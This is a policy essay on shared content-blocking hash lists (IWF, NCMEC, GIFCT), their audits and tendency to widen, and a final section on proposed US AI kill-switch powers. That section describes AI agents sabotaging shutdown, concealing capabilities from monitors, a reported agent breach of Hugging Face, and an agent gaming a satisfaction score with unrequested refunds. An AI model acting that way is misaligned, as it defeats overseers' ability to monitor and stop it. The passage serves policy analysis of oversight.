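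The inspectors were more worried about the IWF being too cautious than about it going too far. English law sorts criminal images of children into categories A, B and C. The IWF used to draw the line between category C and legal images so strictly that analysts took no action on some pictures they believed were criminal. On advice from the chair of the inspection panel, it relaxed its restrictions but still required images to meet the criminal standard. The 2022 team welcomed the analysts' greater confidence in borderline cases. An outside inspection can make a list longer, and here the chair who advised on the change also led the panel that reviewed it.

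Hedley and colleagues preferred wrongly removing an image to wrongly leaving it up, because people can appeal against a removal but nobody can challenge a decision to leave an image alone. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people can only appeal if they know what has happened. By November 2022 nobody had used the appeal against a takedown. Between January 2018 and October 2019 the IWF received 55 complaints, 54 of them about blocked sites or pages, and upheld none. The inspectors examined examples and agreed with the outcomes. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* criticised the IWF for not publishing its appeal findings and asked for figures and reasons.

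The IWF has also failed to fully keep two of its commitments. Macdonald recommended that each inspection team include an expert in human rights law, and the board accepted. An earlier team had Andrew Charlesworth as its human rights adviser, according to the University of Bristol's *Andrew Charlesworth appointed to Internet Watch Foundation Hotline audit team*, but the 2019 and 2022 teams listed nobody in that role, although a retired judge may know the subject well. The IWF also promises an inspection every two years in its *Audits and inspections*, but three years passed between the 2019 and 2022 inspections, and no report of a later one seems to be public.

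### How often trained reviewers disagree

An audit's result depends on how much competent people agree about the same picture. Rottier (2025) tested this agreement with real police material in *Beyond Accuracy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. She worked with the ATKM, the Dutch authority that acts against online terrorist content and CSAM, and interviewed 14 people from seven organisations, including the IWF, GIFCT and Interpol. NCMEC did not respond to her request.

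In the experiment, two officers from the Dutch National Police classified 2,031 images and videos as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". Every file came from the police database and already had one vote from an earlier reviewer. The officers could not see anyone else's votes in the blind round, but in the open round they took turns and could see the earlier votes. The police software listed some visually similar files separately, so the results cover 1,140 items in the blind round and 1,373 in the open round.

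The officers agreed on 89.4% of items in the blind round and 97.1% in the open round. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the files were CSAM and two people who often choose the same label will often match. Rottier therefore also used Cohen's kappa, a standard correction:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each officer used each label. In the blind round *p*<sub>o</sub> was 0.894. Both officers labelled about four-fifths of the items CSAM, so *p*<sub>e</sub> was about 0.68, which gives a kappa of 0.67. In the open round kappa was 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

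Almost all the disagreement in the blind round was over whether items were CSAM or "other". One officer labelled 169 items "other", and the second officer thought 63 of those were CSAM.

Officers seem to agree more when they can see a colleague's vote, but that doesn't mean their classifications are more accurate. An officer may notice something they had missed, or may simply go along with the colleague. The officers told Rottier that they looked at other votes in doubtful cases and were more likely to follow people they trusted, but would not support a classification they could not defend in court. The two rounds also used different files. The open round had about twice as many animal files, which the officers almost never disagreed about, and this may explain part of the increase in agreement.

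These results give context for NCMEC's 99.99% but don't contradict it. The files on NCMEC's list had already passed three reviews, which would have removed many doubtful ones, and the auditors knew the earlier verdict. The Dutch files had only one vote, and the police had chosen them to cover a range of ages and severity. The thesis measures how hard the judgement is but gives no error rate for any list in use.

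The experiment also bears on how many reviewers a list needs. One organisation in the study had moved from three reviewers to two, because an internal evaluation found that the third added little. In the open round, however, the two officers agreed with each other but not with the earlier reviewer on 76 of the 1,373 items, or 5.5%. A third opinion would at least have marked those items as doubtful. It would also expose reviewers who are already overloaded to more distressing material. One officer told Rottier they had reviewed 120,000 images the day before and had probably missed something.

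Rottier then discussed 49 items, mostly images, with the officers. The most common issue was whether a picture belonged to a series. Under a 2010 Dutch Supreme Court ruling, a set of connected pictures can count as CSAM if some of them are unmistakably sexual. Officers would therefore disagree about a harmless-looking picture, because only those who recognised the set would classify it as illegal. The IWF's inspectors also approved of acting on pictures from the early part of a series.

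Entries like these can mislead anyone who checks a list one file at a time. An auditor who sees only the harmless-looking picture, and not the rest of the set, may wrongly report it as a mistake. A company's reviewer who opens a match may wrongly clear it for the same reason.

The experiment had no category for terrorist content, and the interviews suggest that few people could say how well reviewers would agree on it. Seven of the 14 interviewees either did not understand how organisations verify terrorist hashes or were unsure of the details. One interviewee asked whether wishing Anders Breivik a happy birthday online glorifies a terrorist crime.

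Rottier did not reveal which workflow belonged to which organisation, but the description of one of the five closely matches GIFCT. It is a consortium with a published taxonomy and human rights criteria for membership, and its members add hashes directly. The consortium prescribes no process for verifying an entry. Members can flag a hash they think is mislabelled and ask for another review, so any second opinion comes after the hash is already in use.

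### What outsiders know about GIFCT's list

In July 2020 human rights and digital rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch, wrote to GIFCT's director, Nicholas Rasmussen, with concerns about governments' influence on GIFCT and about a database that outsiders could not examine. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) looked mainly at governance and policies in the human rights assessment that GIFCT published in 2021. BSR reported bias in the design of the list but did not estimate how many entries were wrong.

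GIFCT credits the assessment with one recent change, the addition of two elected members to its Operating Board. Discord and Twitch won the seats for 2026. The change gives smaller companies a say, but it came more than four years after the recommendation and put no outsider on the board. BSR still works with GIFCT, and in 2025 the two carried out human rights reviews of five companies. GIFCT plans to do these reviews itself from 2026. The reviews cover the companies' policies, not the hashes they share.

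In a later review, a working group examined the criteria for including content in the database, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, worked with GIFCT on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT said it would implement recommendations throughout 2025, but did not specify them in its notice.

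In the database chapter of its 2025 report, GIFCT describes member feedback and why members withdraw hashes. It also announces a new group for 2026 that will discuss audio, web addresses and the paths users take between services. The chapter does not attribute any of this to START, so readers cannot tell which recommendations GIFCT carried out.

The feedback covers about 2% of the list, or roughly 48,000 hashes. That is far more than an auditor would need to sample, but it is not an audit, because members choose which entries to comment on and probably comment mostly on those that turn up on their own services. They also belong to the same organisation as the company that added the entry, and nobody requires them to apply a common test. If 5% of the entries without feedback were wrong, there would be about 118,000 bad entries, and the feedback could look the same as it does now. An independent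 reviewer who checked the original files for a random sample of 1,000 entries would learn much more about the list as a whole.

### Why an audit is difficult

The law is the most obvious obstacle to auditing a child-abuse list. Hedley and colleagues pointed out that the IWF's own work would be a crime without a defence in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and that staff who relied on it would have to prove it applied. An outside auditor would need similar protection. NCMEC showed that this can be done by having its auditors work on its premises and take no files away.

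The law is usually less of an obstacle to checking terrorist content, because many countries allow researchers and journalists to watch it. The bigger obstacle is that GIFCT has no central archive of the originals. Each company keeps its own files under its own retention policy, then deletes them to comply with privacy laws. Members may withdraw a hash once they no longer have the file, but GIFCT does not say they must. GIFCT and its members may therefore no longer have the originals for some entries.

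Auditors cannot judge an entry from its hash alone, because even a partial reconstruction of the original would not show whether a video praised an attack or reported it. They could instead examine uploads that match the entry, which would also show how people were using the material. This would miss entries that never match anything, and every company that uses the list would have to cooperate.

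Companies also fear that opening the list would help propagandists evade it. A confidential audit avoids most of that risk. NCMEC's auditors, for example, published totals but no entries. Cryptographers have proposed ways to prove certain facts about a secret list without revealing it, but such a proof cannot show whether a speech glorifies terrorism.

An auditor of GIFCT's list would also need a standard to apply. Concentrix could use a definition in federal law, but GIFCT's criteria are flexible, so two careful auditors might disagree about an entry without either having made a mistake.

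### Known and alleged errors

Most of the well-known errors did not involve a hash list. In December 2008 the IWF put the Wikipedia article about the album *Virgin Killer* on its list of web addresses because the cover showed a naked girl. British internet providers then sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering servers, so a very large number of people appeared to share a handful of IP addresses. Wikipedia's volunteers block vandals by IP address, so blocking one vandal now blocked everyone behind the same server. As a result, most British users without an account could not edit.

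Wikipedia's operators complained, and the IWF reconsidered. It still thought the image was potentially illegal, but removed the page from the list after four days because the picture was decades old and widely available. The IWF had therefore misjudged the context, and could correct the mistake quickly because the block was visible and affected one of the world's most popular websites. The IWF did not start hashing images until 2015.

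No one has shown that GIFCT's list contributed to the loss of the Syrian Archive's videos either. A company that removed such a video by mistake could share its hash, but nobody outside the companies knows how often that has happened.

In April 2019 the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, reported that a French police unit had sent it demands to remove more than 550 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The library at first blamed Europol, which ran the system that delivered the notices. The addresses included the main page for Project Gutenberg's collection of free books and other pages linking to millions of items. The Archive could see that the demands were absurd and said so publicly. These were referrals, so they involved no hashes.

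One lawsuit directly alleged misuse of GIFCT's database. In February 2022 adult performers sued Meta and the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site, in a federal court in California. They claimed that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put content from performers who used rival sites on a terrorist list, making their posts hard to find on social media. Meta and OnlyFans denied it, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for the theory. In November 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the claims against Meta. At that stage a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had misused the list. No later finding of misuse has come to light.

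The performers may have been wrong, and a fall in traffic has many possible causes. But although they had the photographs and could have computed the hashes themselves, they had no way to find out whether the hashes were in the database.

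## Why do shared lists widen, and when have they stayed narrow?

Legal scholars have proposed three explanations for why systems like shared safety lists expand: pressure from governments, cooperation between companies, and the ease of each further step.

### Pressure, cooperation and price

In 2008 Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube take down hundreds of al-Qaeda videos. YouTube removed 80 that broke its rules and left many others up. Lieberman had little leverage, because a US law against extremist videos would probably have violated the First Amendment. *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (Citron, 2018) compares his failure with the success of European officials, who could credibly threaten to legislate. In 2016 the big companies accepted a code on hate speech and announced the terrorism database.

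Citron expects censorship creep where officials can make such threats and the rules are vaguely worded. Secrecy makes it worse, because nobody outside can object to an addition. Companies also apply their terms of service worldwide, so a concession to one government affects users everywhere.

She supports the point about leverage with the contrasting case of intimate images posted without consent. Campaigners, who could embarrass companies but not fine them, were pressing the platforms by 2011. The largest platforms changed their rules only after well-known people protested in 2014 about the posting of their own nude photographs.

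Douek pays more attention to the companies. She finds the same sequence in one field after another. People identify a threat that companies could tackle better together, critics warn about free speech, and the scheme goes ahead anyway on the understanding that it will stay within tight limits. The next proposal then cites that scheme as a model. Companies also benefit from acting together, because none of them has to take the blame alone for a hard decision.

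On this account, cooperation should spread even to material that nobody can define well, though no shared list of political material is publicly known. Technology companies may also have been in the habit of cooperating before the child-abuse lists existed. James Grimmelmann, reviewing her essay for the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, adds that they had long worked together against spam and security threats, and so had jointly decided what could pass through their systems. They might have built a terrorism database without the example of PhotoDNA.

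Lists may also widen because an early decision makes a later one cheaper, which requires neither a threat nor a cartel. This explanation comes from the law professor Volokh (2003). *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about a decision you oppose. Besides lowering the cost of the later decision, the early one can change what people find acceptable, seem too small to be worth resisting, or give its supporters momentum. A clear line between the two decisions offers little protection, because other voters, judges and legislators may draw the line somewhere else.

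*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal article, treats slippery slopes mainly as chains of argument, since people who make law and policy usually have to justify what they do. Both views fit the events of 2016. Supporters of eGLYPH argued by analogy from PhotoDNA, and companies had also learned from PhotoDNA how to run such a system.

### A system that already exists

Volokh illustrates the cost mechanism with a hypothetical vote on street cameras. In his example, 20% of the public want no cameras. Another 20% want cameras only if the police soon wipe the tapes and use no face recognition. The remaining 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. But 30% of each pro-camera group think cameras cost too much.

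The full version would fail if it were proposed at the start, because only 42% of the public would vote for it. The modest version passes with 56%, which is that 42% plus 14% from the cautious group. A few years later there is a proposal to add face recognition and archives. The cameras are already up, so cost is no longer an objection and all 60% vote in favour. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the cautious voters who backed the modest version helped bring about the result they most wanted to avoid.

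The same reasoning applies to a shared list. In the invented example below, building a system with one category of content costs 10, and adding each further category costs 1. The companies and officials who make the decisions value the four possible categories at 12, 6, 4 and 2.

| Category | Value to those who decide | Value minus the cost of building (10) | Value minus the cost of adding (1) | The same, minus harm to others (4) |
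|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +2 | already built | already built |
| B | 6 | −4 | +5 | +1 |
| C | 4 | −6 | +3 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −8 | +1 | −3 |

Only category A justifies building the system. B, C and D together would only break even, because they are worth 12 in total and would cost 12. But once the system exists for A, each of the others is easily worth adding.

The right-hand column includes people who have no vote on what gets added. Suppose each added category does 4 units of harm to people whose posts the companies wrongly remove, such as reporters or archivists of war crimes evidence. Category B is still worth adding, but C and D now do more harm than good. The people who decide don't suffer this harm, so they add C and D anyway.

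Category A produces a gain of 2 and B adds 1, so if the companies stopped there, the combined gain for everyone would be 3. Adding C and D turns this into a loss of 1 compared with never building the system, although each step looked worthwhile to those who took it. Someone who foresaw all four steps might therefore oppose A, and the gain of 3 would be lost. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. His remedy is a firm right that blocks the later steps, so that people who fear them can safely accept the early one.

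The example depends on treating the harm as the same for B, C and D, though removing intimate images probably wrongs fewer people than removing material that "glorifies" an attack. It also assumes that A harms nobody by mistake, which is roughly true of pictures of young children being abused. Companies also bear some of the harm from their errors when newspapers report them.

British website blocking fits the mechanism closely, since BT expected each new address to cost £100 to add once it had Cleanfeed. The terrorism database fits less well, because the companies built a new list and so saved mostly on learning how to do it. Volokh allows for this, arguing that a modest experiment that works teaches people how to run a larger one and reassures those who doubted that anyone could run it properly.

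### What prompts an addition

Adding to a shared list may be easy, but somebody still has to want the addition. A crisis can create that demand. By the month after the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's founders had a standing procedure for attackers' footage. Political pressure can also favor widening. According to Douek, Facebook's Monika Bickert later told a Senate committee that expanding the forum's mandate to a broader variety of violent incidents was one of the things the companies had done over time. The senators wanted action, so the wider mandate counted as an achievement.

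Legal threats probably hastened the December 2016 announcement, and Citron adds evidence from that week. In May the same four companies had signed a code with the European Commission, promising to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission's first assessment found that they had reviewed only 40% that quickly and removed 28% of what the testers reported. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, warned them that they would have to act quickly to convince her that the non-legislative approach could work. The companies announced the database the day before the assessment came out.

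Citron infers that the companies chose the date to soften the criticism. That is plausible, though they had been discussing the project for months. Jourová's complaint is better evidence of creep. She listed "online radicalisation" and "fake news" among the companies' failures, although the code covered only illegal hate speech. Officials had widened their demands within seven months, before any new rule required it.

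Vague categories can widen a list without any change to the rules. Under GIFCT's flexible criteria, for example, a company can add a new group's video. In the assessment of the hate-speech code, twelve organisations reported posts under the same definition, but the companies removed about 60% of what some organisations reported and only 5% of what others did. This suggests that careful people can differ widely over loose wording, though some of the gap may reflect how the companies treated different languages or countries. Vague criteria do not necessarily make a list much longer.

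Adding entries is also easier than removing them. Analysts add entries as part of their daily work, while a removal depends on someone noticing a mistake. NCMEC deleted the entries its auditors had flagged within days, but finding them had taken weeks.

Individual entries do get removed, as GIFCT's withdrawals show. Removing a whole category is harder, because someone would have to argue publicly for letting some terrorist material back onto the services.

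### Two organisations that kept to child abuse

NCMEC's list appears to have stayed narrow, although its operators could add the hash of a beheading video with almost no effort. Citron wrote in 2018 that the NCMEC database "has not morphed into a tool for censorship of other types of material", and the later audit, in which almost every file met the federal definition of child pornography, supports her. If lists widened simply because adding entries is easy, NCMEC's should have widened long ago.

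The list has widened from children under 12 to anyone under 18, but it has stayed limited to child sexual exploitation.

The IWF once had a wider remit. The internet industry founded it in 1996, under government pressure, as a hotline for reports of criminal content. Melon Farmers, a British website that follows censorship, reproduces a notice from a period when the remit covered child sexual abuse images hosted anywhere and three kinds of material hosted in the UK: criminally obscene adult content, incitement to racial hatred, and drawn or computer-generated images of child abuse. The notice describes the drawn and computer-generated images as an extension, so the remit was growing at that point.

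The IWF's remit then shrank twice. The organisation reportedly dropped racial hatred from it in April 2011, after the police had opened their own website for such reports, and dropped adult content in 2017. Official documents are consistent with both dates but don't confirm them. Lord Macdonald's audit describes a remit without racial hatred in 2013, and the inspectors who visited in November 2019 recorded that adult content was no longer part of it.

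The police website is enough to explain the change in 2011. For adult content, the best evidence is the advice the IWF had received. In *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, Macdonald argued that a private body with no lawyers on its staff should not be deciding what was obscene. The test in the 1959 Obscene Publications Act asks whether material tends to "deprave or corrupt" its audience, and juries had become less willing to convict. A 2008 law against extreme pornography was hardly clearer in practice. Of the 78 convictions under it in 2012, 71 were for images of bestiality, which left few cases to guide an analyst on anything else. Most child abuse images are much easier to identify than obscene or extreme adult material.

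He also thought the IWF would lose little. In 2012 it received 3,320 reports of adult content and acted on none of them. Macdonald says this was because it assessed none as potentially criminal, while the Internet Watch Foundation (2013) says the material was outside its remit because none of it was hosted in the UK. On either account, this part of the remit had almost no practical effect.

These changes affected what the organisation would handle, not what was on its shared list. For adult content, the IWF could only ask British hosts to take material down. It had no role in blocking, and its list of web addresses covered only child sexual abuse. So the IWF is good evidence that an organisation can narrow its work, but weaker evidence that anyone will remove a category from a shared list once companies are using it.

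### What the narrow cases have in common

At both clearinghouses, trained analysts apply a definition that they did not write and cannot change. NCMEC could add videos of executions without approval from Congress, but it could then no longer say that every entry met the federal definition of child pornography. GIFCT's members write their own criteria and can revise them in a meeting. This is probably the most important difference, but a fixed definition does not prevent other uses of the blocking system. In the Newzbin2 case, the High Court put Cleanfeed to another use while the IWF's list stayed the same.

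Grimmelmann argues that a single shared list suits child abuse images because companies agree so widely about them that it would be wasteful for each to keep its own. Companies that agree this closely have no reason to push for a looser rule.

Other organisations also took on the unwanted tasks. The police took reports of racial hatred, and companies that wanted a shared list of terrorist videos set up a separate database. NCMEC's list may have stayed narrow partly because people who wanted to widen it had these alternatives. That should be little comfort to anyone worried about the total amount of material that companies remove.

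Outside review alone does not explain the narrowing, because GIFCT added new kinds of content after its own human rights assessment. If a rule is unfair because it covers one group but not a similar one, making it fairer will often mean extending it to both.

Two organisations are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since both work on child sexual abuse, where nearly all the conditions occur together. A better test would be a power that has a written legal rule and independent checks but covers a less clearly defined subject.

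### Delayed-notice search warrants

American law supplies one. Police officers who search a home normally have to tell the occupant. Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks, lets a judge allow officers to search first and give notice later. These "sneak and peek" warrants, as they are often called, still require probable cause.

According to Informed Comment (2014), a blog that carried an analysis of the warrants, the Justice Department told Congress it needed the power to investigate terrorists without tipping them off. An initial official count found only 47 such warrants. Some federal courts had allowed similar searches before 2001, so not all of them stem from the Act.

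A later law required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to report the numbers to Congress every year, starting with fiscal 2007. Its *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 16,987 requests in the year to September 2023. Judges granted 16,881 as requested and 33 with changes, and refused 73. The table also includes the office's figures for 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. The totals for those years are estimates, calculated from the number and percentage of warrants that allowed a 30-day delay.

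| Year to 30 September | Warrants granted | Share citing drug offences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 16,000 | 72% |
| 2019 | about 18,000 | 72% |
| 2020 | about 19,500 | 71% |
| 2022 | about 18,100 | 71% |
| 2023 | 16,914 | 72% |

Fraud came next, at 8% of warrants in 2018 and 6% in 2023. Weapons offences were third in 2023 with 5%, so terrorism must have accounted for less. For an earlier year, Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases* reports that 51 of more than 11,000 requests concerned terrorism, less than half of one per cent.

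Section 213 applied to every federal offence from the day it passed, so the law did not widen, though this looks like function creep. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* quotes a critic who found that scope astonishing, since the power covered student loan cases as well as weapons of mass destruction. According to the same passage, the Justice Department had admitted to a senator by October 2003 that it used the power in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism. Officials did not entirely hide the wider purpose. In 2005 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, defended the warrants as a tool against both terrorism and "serious criminal conduct".

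The law's text differed from the reason most people heard for it. Judges checked each request against the text, which did not require a link to terrorism. NCMEC's auditors also checked against a written rule, but that rule matched the justification given for it. Both cases suggest that independent checks can hold a system to its written rule but not to what its supporters promised.

The yearly reports made the mismatch visible but have not obviously reduced it. The share of drug cases hardly moved between 2018 and 2023. The courts also sometimes published late, and according to Informed Comment, the figures for 2011, 2012 and 2013 all came out together. Investigators may have good reason to delay notice in a drug case, because a warning could lead suspects to destroy evidence. The figures show that the power had moved far from its advertised use, but not whether the new use was worse.

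### The systems that nobody writes about

The cases so far are limited as evidence of how often lists widen, because each is one that somebody noticed. A list that does the same job for 20 years gives a journalist or a law professor little to write about. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that 100 sharing schemes exist and 20 of them widen, and that writers cover all 20 but only 8 of the other 80. Someone who read everything published would conclude that 20 of 28 schemes, or 71%, widen, when the true figure is 20%.

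The security cooperation that Grimmelmann mentions is the kind of scheme that may be missing. He says that companies in dozens of countries now take part in operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Most people have never heard of these operations, but that doesn't show whether their purposes have stayed the same.

Secrecy can also hide a list's widening, so that people wrongly count it as narrow. NCMEC's list is probably a real exception, because auditors opened the files. Without that audit, its reputation for staying narrow would rest mainly on a lack of complaints, and users of a secret list are badly placed to complain.

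Histories of function creep also leave out schemes that were never built. Apple dropped its plan to scan photos for child-abuse images after critics predicted that governments would demand wider scanning, so nobody can know whether they were right. If they were wrong, the plan would have found abuse images with little harm to anyone else, and that loss does not appear in these histories.

For a related reason, Volokh accepts that slippery slope arguments have limited use. A society has to accept some speech restrictions, some searches and a police force, even though each could lead to something worse, as police forces have in some countries. England, Australia and New York City registered guns and later confiscated some, but he says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause the confiscation.

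A fair test of how often shared lists widen would take every sharing scheme launched in a given period, including the unremarkable ones, and compare each one's written purpose at launch with what it covered years later. No study of hash lists seems to have done this, so the share of them that widen is unknown.

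## How widely are the proposed powers to cut off AI drawn?

Most American proposals for cutting off AI agents are still bills or drafts, unlike Section 213 of the Patriot Act, so people can compare their wording with their supporters' reasons before they take effect. How much the wording matters depends partly on what a cutoff does in practice.

### Where someone can stop an agent

An AI agent relies on a model that runs on somebody's computers and produces the agent's next step, and it usually reaches that model through a customer account. It also carries credentials, which are digital keys that prove to other systems what it may use. The services it acts on, such as an email system or a bank, have to let it in. Someone can interrupt the agent at each of these points.

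The developer can stop the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure for its own agents. A monitoring system scans an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors detect sabotage. It tested them ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so a company that can stop a model may not know that it needs to.

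A supplier can also suspend an account. MuleSoft, owned by the business software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

Whoever issued a credential can revoke it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, an executive at the security company DigiCert advises businesses to give each agent its own identity on their cloud platform, so they can withdraw access from one agent at a time. Another specialist recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so an agent eventually loses access even if nobody is watching it.

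The last option is to refuse the agent access to a network or service. The Indian Express reports that on 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike introduced a kill switch that lets a customer's security team terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access.

| Point of cutoff | Who acts | Example in late 2026 | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company running the model | OpenAI's procedure for pausing its own agents | Every agent that uses the model on that company's computers, but not copies that others have downloaded |
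| Account | The supplier | MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | That supplier's service |
| Credential | The issuer | Revocation through a cloud platform such as AWS Bedrock | Every system that relies on the credential and checks whether it is still valid |
| Access | The service, or a customer's security team | CrowdStrike's kill switch | One organisation's systems |

None of these products works like a shared hash list. If one supplier suspends a customer, the product does not notify other suppliers, and the customer can open an account elsewhere. The widest existing cutoff is a developer stopping its own model, which affects every business that uses it. Jason Rebholz, who runs an agent-security company, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today.

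A cutoff built into computer chips could reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need to be made more secure against determined attackers, and every country with access to the most advanced chips would have to agree to use it.

### What companies would have to be able to do

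The most detailed proposal is a bill by US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, so the breach probably affected when the bill was introduced more than how it was worded.

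The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to cut off AI to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to write rules requiring the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from running; cut off users' access to it; suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use; and shut down the whole system.

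The power to suspend accounts is much wider than the bill's title suggests. It applies to accounts that the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, the bill's term for certain serious events. But it also applies to accounts that pose a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Companies write their own terms of service, which commonly forbid conduct that is not catastrophic, such as using a model's output to build a competing product.

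The clause would require only that a company be able to suspend accounts, which large AI companies already do when users break their terms. It would not oblige the company to suspend an account just because the secretary has pointed it out. But the later clause on emergency orders refers back to the same list of actions. Once a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order "any of the actions" on that list, as long as the order is proportionate to the incident. The conditions for issuing an order are therefore narrower than the range of actions it can require.

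Under the bill, the secretary must also consider a graduated framework but need not adopt it. A company would first slow a model down, then disable a particular capability, and only later suspend or shut down the system. The framework could include moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, so the binding rules could come three months before the standards.

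### The four triggers

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of incident and excludes any that happen during red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing.

| Covered incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
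| Conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None |

The first and third triggers can reasonably do without a harm threshold. Waiting for ten people to die before cutting off a system that hides from its monitors or resists being switched off would defeat the purpose of the power.

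The fourth, a loss-of-control scenario, is harder to defend because of its definition, which is that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples, such as subverting a monitoring mechanism or obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission. But it introduces them with the word "including", which lawyers normally read as leaving a list open.

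Suppose a retailer tells an agent to resolve complaints. The agent discovers that refunds raise its customer satisfaction score and starts refunding people who never asked. The retailer loses a few hundred dollars and corrects the agent's instructions. On a literal reading of the definition, this is a covered incident because the agent pursued an unintended goal.

A court might read the general phrase in light of the more serious examples and conclude that Congress did not mean to cover refunds. But companies would have to decide what to report long before a court ruled, because the bill gives them 15 days to report a covered incident after they become aware of it. If a company's agents handled 100 million tasks a day and pursued something nobody had asked for in one of every million, the company would have 100 incidents to report every day, or 36,500 a year. These numbers are invented, but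 with that many reports, companies and officials would probably have to settle on a narrower meaning in practice, and they might not publish it.

Summaries of the bill give a different impression of the power's scope. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes orders to shut down systems that cause "certain catastrophic incidents". Only one of the four triggers requires anything like a catastrophe. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that "the government deems too dangerous". This is too broad, because an order would require something to have happened already, and danger alone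 would not be enough.

### Loss of control and human misuse

All four triggers are mainly about AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network because a criminal told it to is doing what its user wants, so on the most natural reading, the secretary could not issue an order unless the agent also did something else, such as hiding from the developer's monitors.

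The triggers would probably exclude most misuse, but the drafting leaves some doubt. The bill does not define "operator", so it is unclear whether the criminal counts as one. The second trigger covers conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", and the developer did not intend the burglary. If the attack caused $100 million in damage, the government could argue that the developer's lack of intent was enough to meet the trigger. Stating the exclusion in the bill would settle the matter.

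The account-suspension clause covers misuse, since breaking into a hospital is a violation of law. So the bill would require companies to be able to cut off people who break the law, however minor the offence, but in most cases the secretary could order a cutoff only after an AI system had misbehaved.

### Which companies and models it covers

The coverage rules are much narrower than the triggers. They cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt. Few companies could meet both the cost and revenue thresholds.

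Read literally, the revenue test would leave the newest and least familiar systems without a guaranteed off switch. A model that went on sale in September 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the rules would not cover it until 2027 at the earliest. The department might avoid this gap by counting revenue from all of a company's large models together.

The bill might not have covered the breach that drew attention to it either. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the incident began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to it. The bill exempts red-teaming and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports Lieu's position, because an agent that has reached another company's servers has left that environment.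 But it does not define "other structured testing", so the exemption might still apply. The exemption itself is sensible, since developers would have a reason to stop looking for bad behaviour if every discovery counted as an incident.

The secretary would have to update the definitions of the covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. The considerations listed in the bill include the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". A secretary could therefore lower both dollar thresholds without a vote in Congress.

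Yearly changes are reasonable because computing costs and AI capabilities move faster than legislation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much more restrictive proposal, would also have an official adjust its computing threshold each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary's yearly update can change who is covered, but only Congress could change the four triggers. The triggers are already loose, though, so if the secretary lowered the dollar thresholds, many smaller companies would come under them at once.

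### Who would check an order

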